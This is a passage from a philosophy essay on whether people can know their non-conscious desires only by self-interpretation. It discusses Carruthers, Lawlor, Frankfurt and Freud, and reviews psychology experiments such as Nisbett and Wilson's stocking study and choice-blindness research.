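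Lawlor describes a slower search. Katherine is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She begins to notice that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and that she feels what might be envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. Katherine asks herself why she keeps coming back to these thoughts, and infers that a desire is causing them. Then she tries out the words "I want another child" to see whether they stick. At one point she notices that she always imagines a child just like her son, and wonders whether she wants another baby or only wants to have him over again.

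The answer may bring a sense of ease, but Lawlor doesn't think that ease proves it right, because some people will settle for any answer that ends the uncertainty. She thinks it is better evidence if the desire explains why Katherine has had these thoughts, and if accepting that she has it changes the thoughts that follow. For example, Katherine may stop asking whether she wants a child and start wondering how to manage having one.

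Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation and believes people routinely use it to learn of their conscious desires. Smithies objects that her account treats desires as theoretical entities, which people never experience and have to postulate. He thinks people often know what they want without inference. Lawlor agrees about simple cases, such as wanting to get over the flu. Her account is more plausible for a desire like Katherine's, where the feelings are mixed and could have several causes.

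Lawlor sets unconscious desires aside, remarking that people can probably know of them only by inference. This supports Carruthers, but her account also shows a problem with his comparison between Ruth and her friends, because an unfelt desire can cause thoughts and feelings that Ruth notices. Lawlor speculates that desires produce images because images hold a person's attention and so make the desire more likely to be fulfilled. Ruth might find herself composing a gracious speech to the winner weeks before the decision, or notice that her shoulders drop when the director postpones a meeting. Her friends know nothing of the speech unless she tells them. So Ruth may have more evidence than her friends, even if they all have to interpret it.

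### Is the claim true by definition?

In 1999, Carruthers used higher-order thought theory to argue that interpretation is the only way to know one's own non-conscious desires. On this theory, a desire is conscious if it is available to a higher-order thought that needs no inference. If Ruth could tell immediately that she wanted to fail, as she can tell that she is thirsty, her desire would therefore be conscious.

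This makes the claim nearly true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. If a psychologist found people who immediately knew about desires that seemed non-conscious, a higher-order theorist would say those desires had been conscious all along. The theorist could say the same of Ruth's brother if the brother reaches his conclusion without inference. Roche thinks it unclear whether the transparency method is inferential. If it is, the brother's desire could be non-conscious, and Carruthers would have to count the brother's reasoning as self-interpretation, although it uses no evidence about himself.

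The claim is not quite true by definition, because not all indirect knowledge comes from self-interpretation. Ruth might know of her wish only because she believes her therapist's interpretation of her. This exception is harmless, since it gives her no special authority. Rosenthal's version of the theory allows a more awkward exception, because on his view unconscious self-interpretation can make a desire conscious.

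Someone who rejects higher-order theories can't establish the claim in this way. Suppose a conscious desire is just a felt one, and a person can feel a desire without being aware of having it. Then the meaning of "non-conscious" doesn't prevent Ruth from knowing directly of a wish she doesn't feel. The thought that came to her on the bus would be an example, if reliability is enough for knowledge. Psychologists would have to find out whether people ever have such thoughts.

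On the global workspace theory that Carruthers now defends, Ruth's wish is non-conscious because its content is not in working memory. If the system that forms beliefs about her mind gets all its information from working memory, it can't detect the wish directly. But a separate connection might run from her goals to her beliefs about herself, so Carruthers needs evidence that people have no such connection. He tries to provide it in his later work on self-knowledge.

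### Carruthers's interpretive theory

Carruthers (2011), in *The Opacity of Mind*, argues that people's access to their own thoughts is always interpretive, a view he calls the interpretive sensory-access theory. He believes that people work out what they themselves think and want with the same mental system they use to work out what others think and want. This system receives sensory information, which includes what a person perceives and what she pictures or says to herself. It doesn't receive her judgements, decisions or desires directly, so it has to infer them.

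The theory applies both to the desire Ruth is sure of and to the wish she denies. She hears herself say in her head, "I really want that job." She pictures the new office, and her heart beats faster. Her mind-reading system interprets these as signs of a desire for promotion, and she finds herself believing that she wants one. The system has less evidence of her wish to fail. The late application, the quarrel and the careless report each have an innocent explanation, and her belief that she is ambitious makes those explanations seem more plausible. She might even be wrong about wanting the promotion. Perhaps she wants her colleagues' respect and has mistaken this for wanting the job.

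Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others, and Roche counts Quassim Cassam among the recent philosophers who agree. The evidence people use to infer their own states of mind can include inner speech as well as behaviour, which Roche notes that Ryle himself seems to have accepted. Carruthers differs from Lawlor mainly in thinking that people can know what they want only through interpretation, whereas she thinks that they have many ways of knowing it.

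One objection is that Ruth doesn't seem to be interpreting anything when she says that she wants the job. Carruthers replies that the process is too fast to notice. Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, explains that, according to the theory, self-interpretation is swift and unconscious, so its results can seem to come from nowhere. Lawlor defends her own account similarly, pointing out that people cross a furnished room without effort, though a full description of the processing involved would sound impossibly laborious. This reply answers the objection but does not support the theory, because knowledge that involved no interpretation would also seem immediate.

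Carruthers relies on experiments, especially those in which people sincerely misreport their own reasons and attitudes. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers (2011) contends that findings from across cognitive science challenge the traditional belief that people know their own thoughts with more certainty than anyone else could, and in a way that nobody else could. According to Rimkevičius, in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, Carruthers also supports his theory by arguing that it leaves few older discoveries unexplained and makes new predictions. But errors alone can't show that people always interpret themselves, because Goldman can explain them by saying that people sometimes interpret themselves and at other times use their inner sense. Carruthers also has to argue that his theory explains the pattern of errors better, or that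 a second method would be an unnecessary addition.

Frankish (2009), in *How we know our conscious minds*, argues that people know their conscious thoughts by introspection but their unconscious ones only by interpretation. He bases this on a two-level view of the mind. The lower level consists of states that guide behaviour automatically, and the upper level consists of thoughts that a person consciously frames, often in words, and commits herself to. On this view, Ruth knows by introspection that she has resolved to seek promotion, but she can know only by interpretation the wish that keeps interfering with that plan.

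Carruthers rejects the mixed position, arguing that a sentence in inner speech is not itself a decision. When Ruth says to herself "I'll apply again", the words lead her to act only if she takes them to mean that she has decided, and also wants to carry out her decisions. A real decision would settle what she was going to do without that interpretation and desire. So she is directly aware of the words but has to interpret them as a decision. Frankish can reply that conscious deciding consists in making and keeping such commitments. They disagree partly about what should count as a decision, and more evidence about inner speech may not settle that.

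Carruthers also has opponents who think that knowing one's own attitude can be part of having it. He criticises two such views of belief in *On knowing your own beliefs* (2013). Charles Taylor held a similar view of emotions and the desires connected with them, arguing that how people understand a feeling helps to shape it. If Ruth saw her failures as loyalty to her old team, she might want to stay with them in a way she hadn't before. Her friends' interpretation could not have this effect unless she accepted it. But Taylor's view has little bearing on a wish that was already affecting her behaviour before she interpreted it.

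Carruthers allows that people can know their perceptions and mental images without interpretation. Pereplyotchik (2009) objects that people interpret themselves whenever they attribute any mental state to themselves, including sensory states. If that is right, even Kinakin's knowledge of his headache is interpretive. Then either people can have special authority about states they know through interpretation, or they have no special authority even about their headaches.

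Byrne's method does not fit easily into this dispute. In his review of *The Opacity of Mind*, he notes that Carruthers uses "transparent" for any non-interpretive access to mental states, whereas many writers on self-knowledge use the word differently. When Ruth moves from "the promotion would be a good thing" to "I want it", she neither consults an inner detector nor treats her words or feelings as evidence. Carruthers has to show that people don't find out their desires this way, or that the method works only with the help of interpretation. Sinclair and Ruth help his case, since the method would mislead both of them about some of their desires.

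### If all desires need interpretation

The later theory makes it easier to believe that Ruth can discover her wish to fail only by interpreting herself. It also makes that claim much less significant, because Carruthers had come to think that she knows of her desire for promotion by interpretation too. If she still has some authority about her desire for promotion, the need for interpretation can't be what deprives her of authority about her wish to fail.

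Carruthers's own 1999 argument runs into this difficulty. Having set Penelope aside, he relied on Phenumb and said that it is not hard to find out which of Phenumb's projects matter most to him, because "we can ask him". On the later theory, Phenumb also arrives at his answer by interpreting himself. He has less to interpret than most people, since he feels no disappointment when a project fails. Carruthers needs a reason to trust what Phenumb says about his projects that doesn't apply equally to what Penelope says about her pains.

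He could appeal to the amount of evidence. Phenumb can still notice what he says to himself and what he keeps thinking about, and nobody else can. Ruth's desire for promotion fills her daydreams, whereas her wish to fail may show itself only in conduct that her colleagues can see as well as she can. She therefore has an advantage over them in judging the first desire but not the second, although she interprets herself in both cases. Carruthers has suggested something like this to defend people's authority about their own minds. Allen and May raise several worries about the suggestion in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?* and conclude that his theory cannot clearly preserve that authority. Having more evidence doesn't guarantee a better judgement, since hearing herself say repeatedly that she wants the job may only have made Ruth more confident.

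Even if the suggestion works, it does not separate conscious from non-conscious desires as sharply as the 1999 argument did. A non-conscious desire that produced vivid daydreams would give its subject plenty of private evidence, while some ordinary desires give hardly any. Carruthers now distinguishes affective desires, which involve pleasure or displeasure, from goals, and in his post on pleasure and desire he complains that many philosophers conflate the two. A man with a long-standing goal of paying off his mortgage may rarely feel or imagine anything about it. An observer might learn as much about that goal from the man's bank statements as the man learns from his own thoughts.

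Carruthers could instead distinguish between interpretation that people notice and interpretation that they don't. Ruth is unaware of having inferred that she wants the promotion, so the desire seems to just be there. If she accepts that she wants to fail, she will remember inferring this from the dates on her applications and from arguments with her friends. This might explain why the wish to fail would strike her as something she had found out about herself, as she might find out that she snores. But it would not show that she was less reliable about this wish than about her desire to succeed. She would at least have checked her evidence for the wish, which she has never done for the desire to succeed.

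## Why might a non-conscious desire seem to come from outside oneself?

Carruthers thinks that a non-conscious desire will seem to its subject to lie outside her, so he has to explain why desires differ in this way from snoring. If Ruth learned that she snores, she might be embarrassed, but she wouldn't think that someone else was snoring.

### Three ways for a desire to be external

A desire can feel external because the person feels none of its pull. Ruth feels drawn to the new office and the higher salary, but not to failure. A desire can also be external in how she knows of it, if she has to work it out from evidence as her friends do. Or it can be external because she won't accept it. Even after her friends had convinced her that a wish to fail was guiding her conduct, Ruth might insist that it wasn't what she really wanted.

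A person can be immediately aware of a desire without endorsing it. For example, a man who snaps at his children is immediately aware of his urge to shout, but he may refuse to endorse it.

Carruthers gives two reasons why non-conscious desires seem external. First, nobody can imagine such a desire from the inside, which suggests that Ruth won't experience it as hers. Second, she can know of it only by interpreting herself, which suggests that she will know of it from the outside. Neither is obviously a reason for her to reject it. Yet Carruthers writes that conscious subjects tend to "identify with, and regard as their own" only their conscious desires, which sounds like a claim about which desires they accept.

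Carruthers says that subjects fail to identify with their non-conscious desires for essentially the same reason that other people do, but "identify" may mean something different in the two cases. An observer identifies with someone by imagining being in her position. A nurse can identify with a patient's thirst in this way without thinking that the thirst is her own. Ruth identifies with a desire of hers when she counts it as part of what she wants, and she might do this even if she can't imagine how the desire feels.

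### Freud's comparison with other minds

Sigmund Freud compared self-knowledge with knowledge of other people in "The Unconscious" (1915) to show that it was legitimate to believe in unconscious mental states. As LacanOnline's *Reading ‘The Unconscious’* (2010) explains, he argued that people already infer that others are conscious, and need only apply the same kind of inference to themselves. If someone notices that she can't connect some of her own acts with the rest of her mental life, they "must be judged as if they belonged to someone else". Ruth's careless report would be one of these acts, so she should ask what she would think if a colleague had written it.

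Freud saw that this inference, taken literally, would put a second person inside Ruth, with a separate consciousness. He rejected that conclusion, partly because a consciousness its owner knows nothing about could hardly be called consciousness. He preferred to say that Ruth's own mind contains states that are not conscious. His view of how people discover these states agrees with Carruthers's, but he did not infer from the way they are discovered that they belong to someone else.

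Freud also noticed that people readily interpret in others acts that they refuse to see as meaningful in themselves, and he thought that something must be hindering them. Wakefield (2025) describes Freud's distinction between two senses of "unconscious". A mental state is descriptively unconscious if the person is not aware of it at the time, and dynamically unconscious if the person is repressing it, which takes continual effort because mental states naturally tend to become conscious.

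Repression makes Freud's patients poor evidence for Carruthers. If Ruth is hiding her wish from herself because it humiliates her, she will probably disown it for the same reason when her friends point it out. Her inability to feel the wish need not play any part in this. Penelope would be a better test because she isn't repressing anything, but nobody can ask her about her desires.

### Learning of a desire and expressing it

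Freud reported in the same paper that when an analyst tells a patient about a repressed idea, the patient knows about it, but at first it goes on affecting him as before.

This gap is central to Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Someone may accept her therapist's evidence that she resents her brother, yet find nothing to resent when she thinks about what he has done. She can report the resentment but cannot avow it, that is, state it as her own view of how he has treated her. Moran thinks such a person relates to her own attitude much as she relates to someone else's. Ruth is in this position if she believes she wants to fail but can see nothing wrong with the promotion.

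But her trouble comes from the clash between the wish and her judgement, and some non-conscious desires involve no such clash. Her brother thinks their father's approval is worth having, so he can avow his desire for it even though he doesn't feel it. Moran's account therefore supports Carruthers only about desires that people cannot see the point of.

Moran also objects to saying that such desires are literally not one's own. In *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, Gorman reports Moran's argument that a desire must belong to someone to exist, and that a person can refuse to identify with a desire only if she already sees it as hers to accept or refuse.

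David Finkelstein explains the difference through expression. A groan can express pain, and so can the words "it hurts". On his view, a mental state is conscious if the person can express it just by saying that she is in it. Suppose Ruth says "I want to fail" because the dates on her applications have convinced her. She has made a claim about herself, and it may be true, but she has no more expressed the wish than her friends do when they say the same about her. If she slams down the form and says "I don't want this job", she may be expressing it.

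*Expression and the Unconscious* (2017) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to defend a similar view. It opposes what Finkelstein calls "detectivism", the view that people speak with authority about their own minds because they have a special way of finding out what is in them. The paper argues instead that an unconscious desire is one that the person, as a speaker, cannot express, though she may have noticed it. It also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of statement apart. If a woman says she wants French fries, it would be odd to ask how she knows. But Ruth's friends could sensibly ask how she knows that she wants to fail, and she would cite the late application and the quarrel.

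This could help Carruthers, whose later theory left him without an explanation of why only some desires seem foreign. Perhaps Ruth's wish to fail seems foreign because she can't express it by saying that she has it, whereas she can express her desire for a job by saying "I want that job." To use this explanation, Carruthers would have to allow that her desire for the job helps to produce those words, and that they do more than report what her mind-reading system has concluded.

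Being unable to express a state is different from rejecting it as one's own. A man who can't cry at his mother's funeral, or talk about her, doesn't think the grief is someone else's.

### Frankfurt and the unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt explains external desires in terms of acceptance. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes identification with one's own desires as the default condition, so familiar that people rarely notice it. In identifying with their desires, people may accept what they find in themselves with approval or in "weary resignation". Holton (2009), in the lecture notes *Identification*, says Frankfurt had come to understand identification as acceptance, so that a person can identify with a desire that she doesn't approve of or thinks trivial. Frankfurt's example of a trivial desire is an idle inclination to flick away a crumb.

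Sometimes a person does not accept a desire as her own. Frankfurt compares obsessional thoughts and sudden wild impulses to twitches and spasms, which happen in a person's body without her moving it. He imagines that a desire to kill his son comes to him out of nowhere. He loves his son, and the desire revolts him. Frankfurt says he would have the desire but would not really want to kill his son, and would have no reason to, not even a weak reason outweighed by stronger ones. On his view, a desire presents a person with the problem of whether to accept it or shut it out, but does not automatically give her a reason to act.

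Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). T. M. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, credits this article with reviving the question of when an action or mental state belongs to a person. The addict craves a drug, but he also wants to stay off it, and he wants this second desire to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that the craving has defeated him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is glad of it.

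Both addicts feel the craving vividly and know about it without having to study their own behaviour. They differ only in whether they accept it, so a person can disown a conscious desire. This is consistent with Carruthers's claim that people identify only with conscious desires, but it makes his explanation harder to accept. If feeling a desire and knowing of it directly don't determine whether someone accepts it, it is unclear why lacking both should prevent him from accepting it.

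Frankfurt also suggests that a person can reject a desire before it becomes non-conscious. When a desire is badly at odds with how someone sees himself, he may push it away and repress it without being aware of doing so. If many non-conscious desires have this history, people will disown many of them, as Carruthers expects. But Carruthers's explanation would have the order wrong, because the person's rejection would have made these desires non-conscious.

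It is less clear what Frankfurt should say about a desire that its subject has never noticed and has neither accepted nor rejected. If people own their desires until they resist them, the desire is already hers, but if owning a desire requires some response to it, the desire is neither hers nor external until she finds out about it. Frankfurt's talk of a default favours the first answer, but he also describes acceptance as something people do with the material they confront when they attend to themselves.

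### Surprise, shame and true selves

In "Alienation and Externality" (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 1999), Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly challenged the evidence from people's feelings of intrusion. In a passage that Gorman quotes, they suggest that people who discover that they are less rational, sane, prudent or moral than they expected may experience the cause of their misbehaviour as alien. They add that this is likely in a culture that glorifies self-control and tends to treat lapses as medical problems. People in such a culture may find it easier to believe that something invaded them than that they knew better and chose badly.

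If Schroeder and Arpaly are right, a desire seems alien when it doesn't fit the person's picture of herself. Ruth thinks of herself as ambitious, so a wish to fail would shock her. Her brother thinks of himself as a devoted son, and he would probably find nothing alien in wanting his father's approval. Neither of them feels the desire, so the absence of feeling can't explain the difference between them.

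Arpaly gives another reason to distrust the feeling of intrusion. She imagines Lynn, who discovers that she is attracted to women and wishes she weren't. A sympathetic professor would probably tell Lynn to accept who she is, but the philosophical literature on identification would lead Lynn to conclude that the attraction isn't truly hers. Gorman replies that philosophers who use a deep self to explain moral responsibility need not deny that the attraction is an authentic part of Lynn.

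Gorman also thinks that philosophers dismiss people's reports of alienation too quickly. Josh Hanagarne, a librarian with Tourette's syndrome, wrote that he saw it as a parasite and named it Misty. A blogger with misophonia, a condition in which harmless repetitive sounds cause extreme distress, described her reaction as a demon that arose inside her. Someone who has never had such an urge may take these descriptions for excuses, because they would be excuses if he gave them for his own lapses. But even sincere reports can be mistaken, since Gorman, following Agnieszka Jaworska, treats a person's taking a state to be their own as only fallible evidence that it is. The urges that Hanagarne and the blogger describe are also intensely conscious, so we can learn little from their reports about how people respond to desires they don't feel.

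Ordinary judgements about whose desire is whose may depend on what the desire is for. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a woman who desires heroin but completely rejects that desire. Many people think the desire is not part of her true self. Another woman, Sandra, has an aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug. She also rejects what she feels, but it is much less tempting to say that her aversion isn't part of her true self. The post concludes that the first woman's desire seemed foreign because it was for heroin, not because she rejected it. These are judgements about other people, and someone might judge her own desires differently. But they fit Schroeder and Arpaly's suggestion that people treat as alien what they would be ashamed to find in themselves.

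### Accepting a desire known only from evidence

The unwilling addict is not a counterexample to Carruthers, because he feels the desire he disowns. A counterexample would have to be someone who accepts a desire as her own even though she doesn't feel it and knows of it only from evidence.

In an example from Carruthers's early work, a man works out from his own conduct that he is a functionalist, but he does not conclude that the belief came from outside him. People may be more willing to accept surprising beliefs than surprising desires, but the example shows that someone can learn about his own mind through interpretation without feeling like a spectator of it.

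A desire could work the same way. Suppose Ruth's brother has never asked himself whether he wants their father's approval. Ruth points out that he went into their father's profession, phones home after every success, and gave up the violin when their father laughed at it. He looks for a feeling of longing but finds none. Then he says, "I suppose I do want him to think well of me", and sees nothing wrong with that. He has accepted a desire that he knows only from his conduct.

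On Gorman's account, the brother's desire may have been his own before Ruth said anything. Gorman proposes that a motivation is internal to a person if she approves of it at least a little, even unknowingly. It is enough that she would see some point in acting on it if she reflected. Gorman also mentions Arpaly and Schroeder's proposal that a desire is part of the self if the person's other mental states oppose it relatively little. The brother's wish for approval meets this condition, since nothing in his mind opposes it. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that Frankfurt's later analysis fails because it rests on people's attitudes towards their own desires. If Taylor is right, what the brother says about the desire may not determine whether he identifies with it.

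Carruthers could reply that accepting a desire tends to make it conscious. After a few weeks the brother may well be able to say what he wants without thinking of the violin or the phone calls, and on a higher-order theory the desire would then be conscious. But he had already accepted the desire on the day Ruth convinced him, when he still had to rely on the evidence. He may also go on feeling nothing, and anyone who thinks conscious desires must be felt should then say that his remains non-conscious.

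The brother is imaginary, like Penelope, so his case shows only that someone could accept such a desire. To find out how many people would, a psychologist would have to give people good evidence of desires they don't feel and record who accepts them. She would also have to include some desires that aren't embarrassing. Otherwise she couldn't tell whether people rejected the desires because they didn't feel them or because they found them unwelcome.

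### Imagination and ownership

Carruthers's appeal to imagination has a more general weakness. Nobody can imagine dreamless sleep from the inside, because being in it isn't like anything. People still say that they slept, and don't feel that the sleeper was someone else. If a state can be one's own even though one can't imagine being in it, Carruthers needs to explain why non-conscious desires are an exception.

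He could say that people identify with desires by feeling their attraction. But the father absorbed in his train timetable doesn't feel his wish for healthy children, and he still regards it as his own. This example isn't decisive, because he feels the desire when it comes back to mind and can imagine that feeling. Long commitments are harder for this view to explain. Frankfurt holds that caring about something involves wanting to go on wanting it and being ready to revive the desire if it fades. A woman who has decided to learn Welsh may go a whole winter without wanting to study. She regards this as a lapse and signs up for a class. She treats the desire as hers because she is committed to keeping it, which doesn't require her to feel it.

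The woman knows that she wants to learn Welsh, and can say so without consulting any evidence. Her example therefore shows that people can own a desire without feeling it, but not that they can own one without knowing about it. No one can knowingly accept a desire before discovering it, but that doesn't imply that they will reject it afterwards.

### Does Penelope have to disown her desire?

By definition, no one feels a non-conscious desire, and if the higher-order theory is right, nearly everyone who has one must first learn of it from the outside. They may then reject the desire, but they don't have to. Rejection may be common when the desire is shameful or hard to make sense of, but Carruthers has not shown that people usually reject desires just because they can't feel them.

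Carruthers can drop the claim that people identify only with their conscious desires and still hold that Penelope may be wrong to deny that she is harmed. Suppose she accepts that she wants the pins to stop, but says it does her no harm when they don't. Her denial still rests on her feeling no distress, so it is no better evidence than it was when she thought the desire had nothing to do with her.

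The unwilling addict may be better off without the drug. When he says that going without it does him no harm, he knows about his craving and has decided that it shouldn't count. If Penelope disowned her desire in the same way, her denial that its frustration harms her might express a decision about what matters to her, and on some views of welfare she would then be right.

Carruthers would disagree, because he thinks frustration can be bad for someone who rejects the desire. He describes a smoker who is trying to give up, badly wants a cigarette and wants that desire to go unsatisfied. He thinks people can properly sympathise with her over the unsatisfied craving. Her wish to resist isn't frustrated, and he believes he has already shown, with his Phenumb example, that the unpleasant feeling isn't what matters. He concludes that they must be sympathising with the frustration of the craving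 itself. But they might be sorry only that she has to struggle against herself, not that she didn't get the cigarette. Penelope has no such struggle, so sympathy may not be appropriate for her even if it is for the smoker.

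## How accurate is self-interpretation, and do observers do better?

Carruthers holds that Penelope is in no better position than an observer to judge whether frustrating her desire harms her, whether she accepts the desire or disowns it. That judgement requires knowing both what Penelope wants and what counts as harm. Psychologists can test how well people know their own wants and whether other people know them better, but almost none of their experiments concern desires that are non-conscious in Carruthers's sense.

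Ruth could be mistaken about her promotion in several ways. She might think she wants it when she doesn't. She might want it but be wrong about why, thinking that the work attracts her when she hopes to impress her brother. Or she might be right about both and still wrongly expect the job to satisfy her. A friend who could correct one of these mistakes might share the others.

### Explaining one's own choices

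The best-known experiments test how well people can explain their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers are used to looking along a row before choosing. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked directly, almost everyone said it had made no difference.

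In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers in a later test. For example, a student who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" was more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the proportion of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, yet they explained answers like "Tide" by saying that it was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

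Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, using ideas they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking back at how they made the choices. For example, a mother's shopping habits seem a more plausible reason for thinking of Tide than a memorised pair of words. If this is right, an observer with the same ideas should give the same explanations and be right or wrong in the same cases.

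Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that prediction. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each reader rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and then said how the details had affected her ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how details like these would affect their own ratings.

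On intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects of the details, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. On the other ratings the readers were very inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did about as badly. Readers and observers agreed closely with each other on all four ratings. Although the readers had made these judgements themselves a few minutes earlier, they were no more accurate than observers who knew only a brief description of each detail.

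This result is the paper's most direct support for Carruthers's comparison between subject and observer, but it has weaknesses. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages. Because each reader rated only one applicant, the experimenters could not tell how the spilled coffee had affected her individually. A reader who said that it had made her like the applicant more might have been right about herself, even if it had no such effect on most readers. Critics who reanalysed the results concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasons.

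The mistakes are also about causes. A shopper who doesn't know why she prefers the stockings on the right still knows that she prefers them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They suggest that people overrate their knowledge of how their minds work because they know so much about what is in them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that the stocking study did not test introspection of a decision, because the researchers asked shoppers what had caused the decision. A shopper might accurately describe feeling each pair in turn and finding the last one smoothest, without knowing that its position made it seem smooth.

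Nisbett and Wilson review some older experiments that concern something closer to desire. In one, by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but not when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards they went nearer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats, but the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were. In most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson found, people's behaviour changed but their reports about their feelings or motives did not.

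Someone watching from the doorway might have noticed a change that the participants did not report. The observer would then have known more than they did about a motive, rather than about a cause. But the participants may have been just as frightened as before and more willing to tolerate the fear. If so, their reports were true and the observer would have misread them.

### Defending a choice one did not make

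The stocking experiment shows that shoppers as a group gave the wrong reasons, but it can't show that any particular shopper did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives wrong reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

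Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including everyone who seemed to have noticed when interviewed later raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Participants did no better when the two faces looked very different. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional with or without a swap. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong face had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair.

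Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) say in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that they introduced the method because psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's research but nobody was continuing it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with participants afterwards had ruled out the possibility that they had spotted the trick but were too embarrassed to mention it.

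It is less clear what the participants got wrong. They may have forgotten which face they preferred and treated the photograph in their hands as evidence. That would be self-interpretation of the kind Carruthers describes in his later work, with a mistaken result because the evidence was false. Or they may have come to prefer the new face once they believed they had chosen it. In that case, they were right about their preference at that moment and wrong only in thinking they had held it all along.

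People do make that second mistake. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions shifted towards the essays, but when asked to recall what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. A student like this can say what she thinks now but doesn't know that she has changed her mind.

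Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) later reversed the trick in *The right face at the wrong place*. They found that people who got the outcome they wanted, but through an incorrect movement, often rejected it with high confidence, and that their later preferences changed as well. The participants seem to have relied on what their hands had done, as an onlooker would have had to, rather than on what they had wanted a moment before.

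None of this shows that an onlooker would do better. The experimenter knew which face each participant had chosen only because he had made the swap. A friend looking over the participant's shoulder would probably have missed it too. Participants also retained some trace of their original choice, since some of their explanations fitted only the face they had first picked. In one example from Johansson and colleagues, a participant looking at a photograph of a solemn woman says he chose her for her smile.

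The choices were also unimportant. Participants were choosing between strangers' faces, with no consequences for themselves, and some had only two seconds to decide. Ruth, by contrast, has wanted a promotion for years, and she would notice if someone assumed she had wanted to avoid it.

### Help from an interviewer

People might do better if someone helped them remember. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 people and let them take as long as they liked to choose. After two of the three swaps, they followed the original procedure. After the remaining swap, the interviewer handed the photograph back face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes helping the participant relive the choice.

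The interviewer asked the participant to go back to the moment when the two photographs appeared, and then asked what she had looked at first, how she had looked at it and what had happened next. The interviewer never asked why, because Petitmengin and colleagues think that this question leads people away from what happened and towards justifications. The participant turned the photograph over only at the end. Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 per cent) after these interviews and 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without them. The 33 per cent is close to what Johansson and colleagues had found when people could take their time.

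Some of the improvement may come from rehearsal. A participant who has spent half an hour recalling a face before seeing any photograph will find it easier to spot the wrong one. In the ordinary procedure, she sees the wrong face within seconds, and it may interfere with her memory of the right one. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the questions never suggested what the face looked like, which anyone can check in the transcripts. But a participant might still have guessed that something was special about the one choice that so interested the interviewer.

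Detecting a swap shows that a participant remembers which face she chose, but not that she knows how she chose it. After the long interviews, participants gave descriptions such as "I look at her globally, then I zoom on the mouth", but there was no independent record to check these against. So the experiment corrects the impression that people cannot recall their choices, but hardly affects the case for Nisbett and Wilson's claim about causes.

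It also suggests that subject and observer should not be treated as rivals. The participant did much worse without the interviewer, who could not have described the participant's thoughts alone. Ruth's friends might get further by asking what happened on the evening she sat down to write her report than by telling her what they think it means. She might remember opening the document, feeling pleased to find an email from her old team and answering it at length. That would be new evidence for her and her friends, though she would still have to work out what it meant.

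### How much each feature matters

A person can know which considerations affect a choice without knowing how much each one counts. Nisbett and Wilson mention a review of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how heavily they relied on various kinds of information. The researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the experts' actual judgements. They found serious discrepancies, but in almost every study the reports and the calculated weights matched to some extent.

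Nisbett and Wilson were not much impressed, because stockbrokers are taught which figures are supposed to matter. A broker might describe those rules accurately without any insight into how he makes his own judgements. They proposed also asking him how a colleague makes judgements. If his description of the colleague predicted his own judgements as well as his description of himself did, he would have shown only that he knew the rules of his trade.

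In *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, first circulated in 2023, Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson and colleagues studied choices for which there are no such rules. They asked people to choose repeatedly between options that differed in several features, estimated from those choices how much weight each person gave each feature, and compared the estimates with the weights people reported. People's reports were a good guide to how they had chosen.

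This is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's more pessimistic conclusions, because people differ in what they care about. Suppose one woman looking for a flat cares most about the journey to work and another cares most about light. If both report this correctly, they can't both be relying on a shared idea of what people want from a flat. Unlike Nisbett and Bellows, researchers who use this method can also check each report against the person's own behaviour rather than a group average. An observer with a complete list of a woman's choices could calculate her weights too, but her friends have usually seen only the flat she took.

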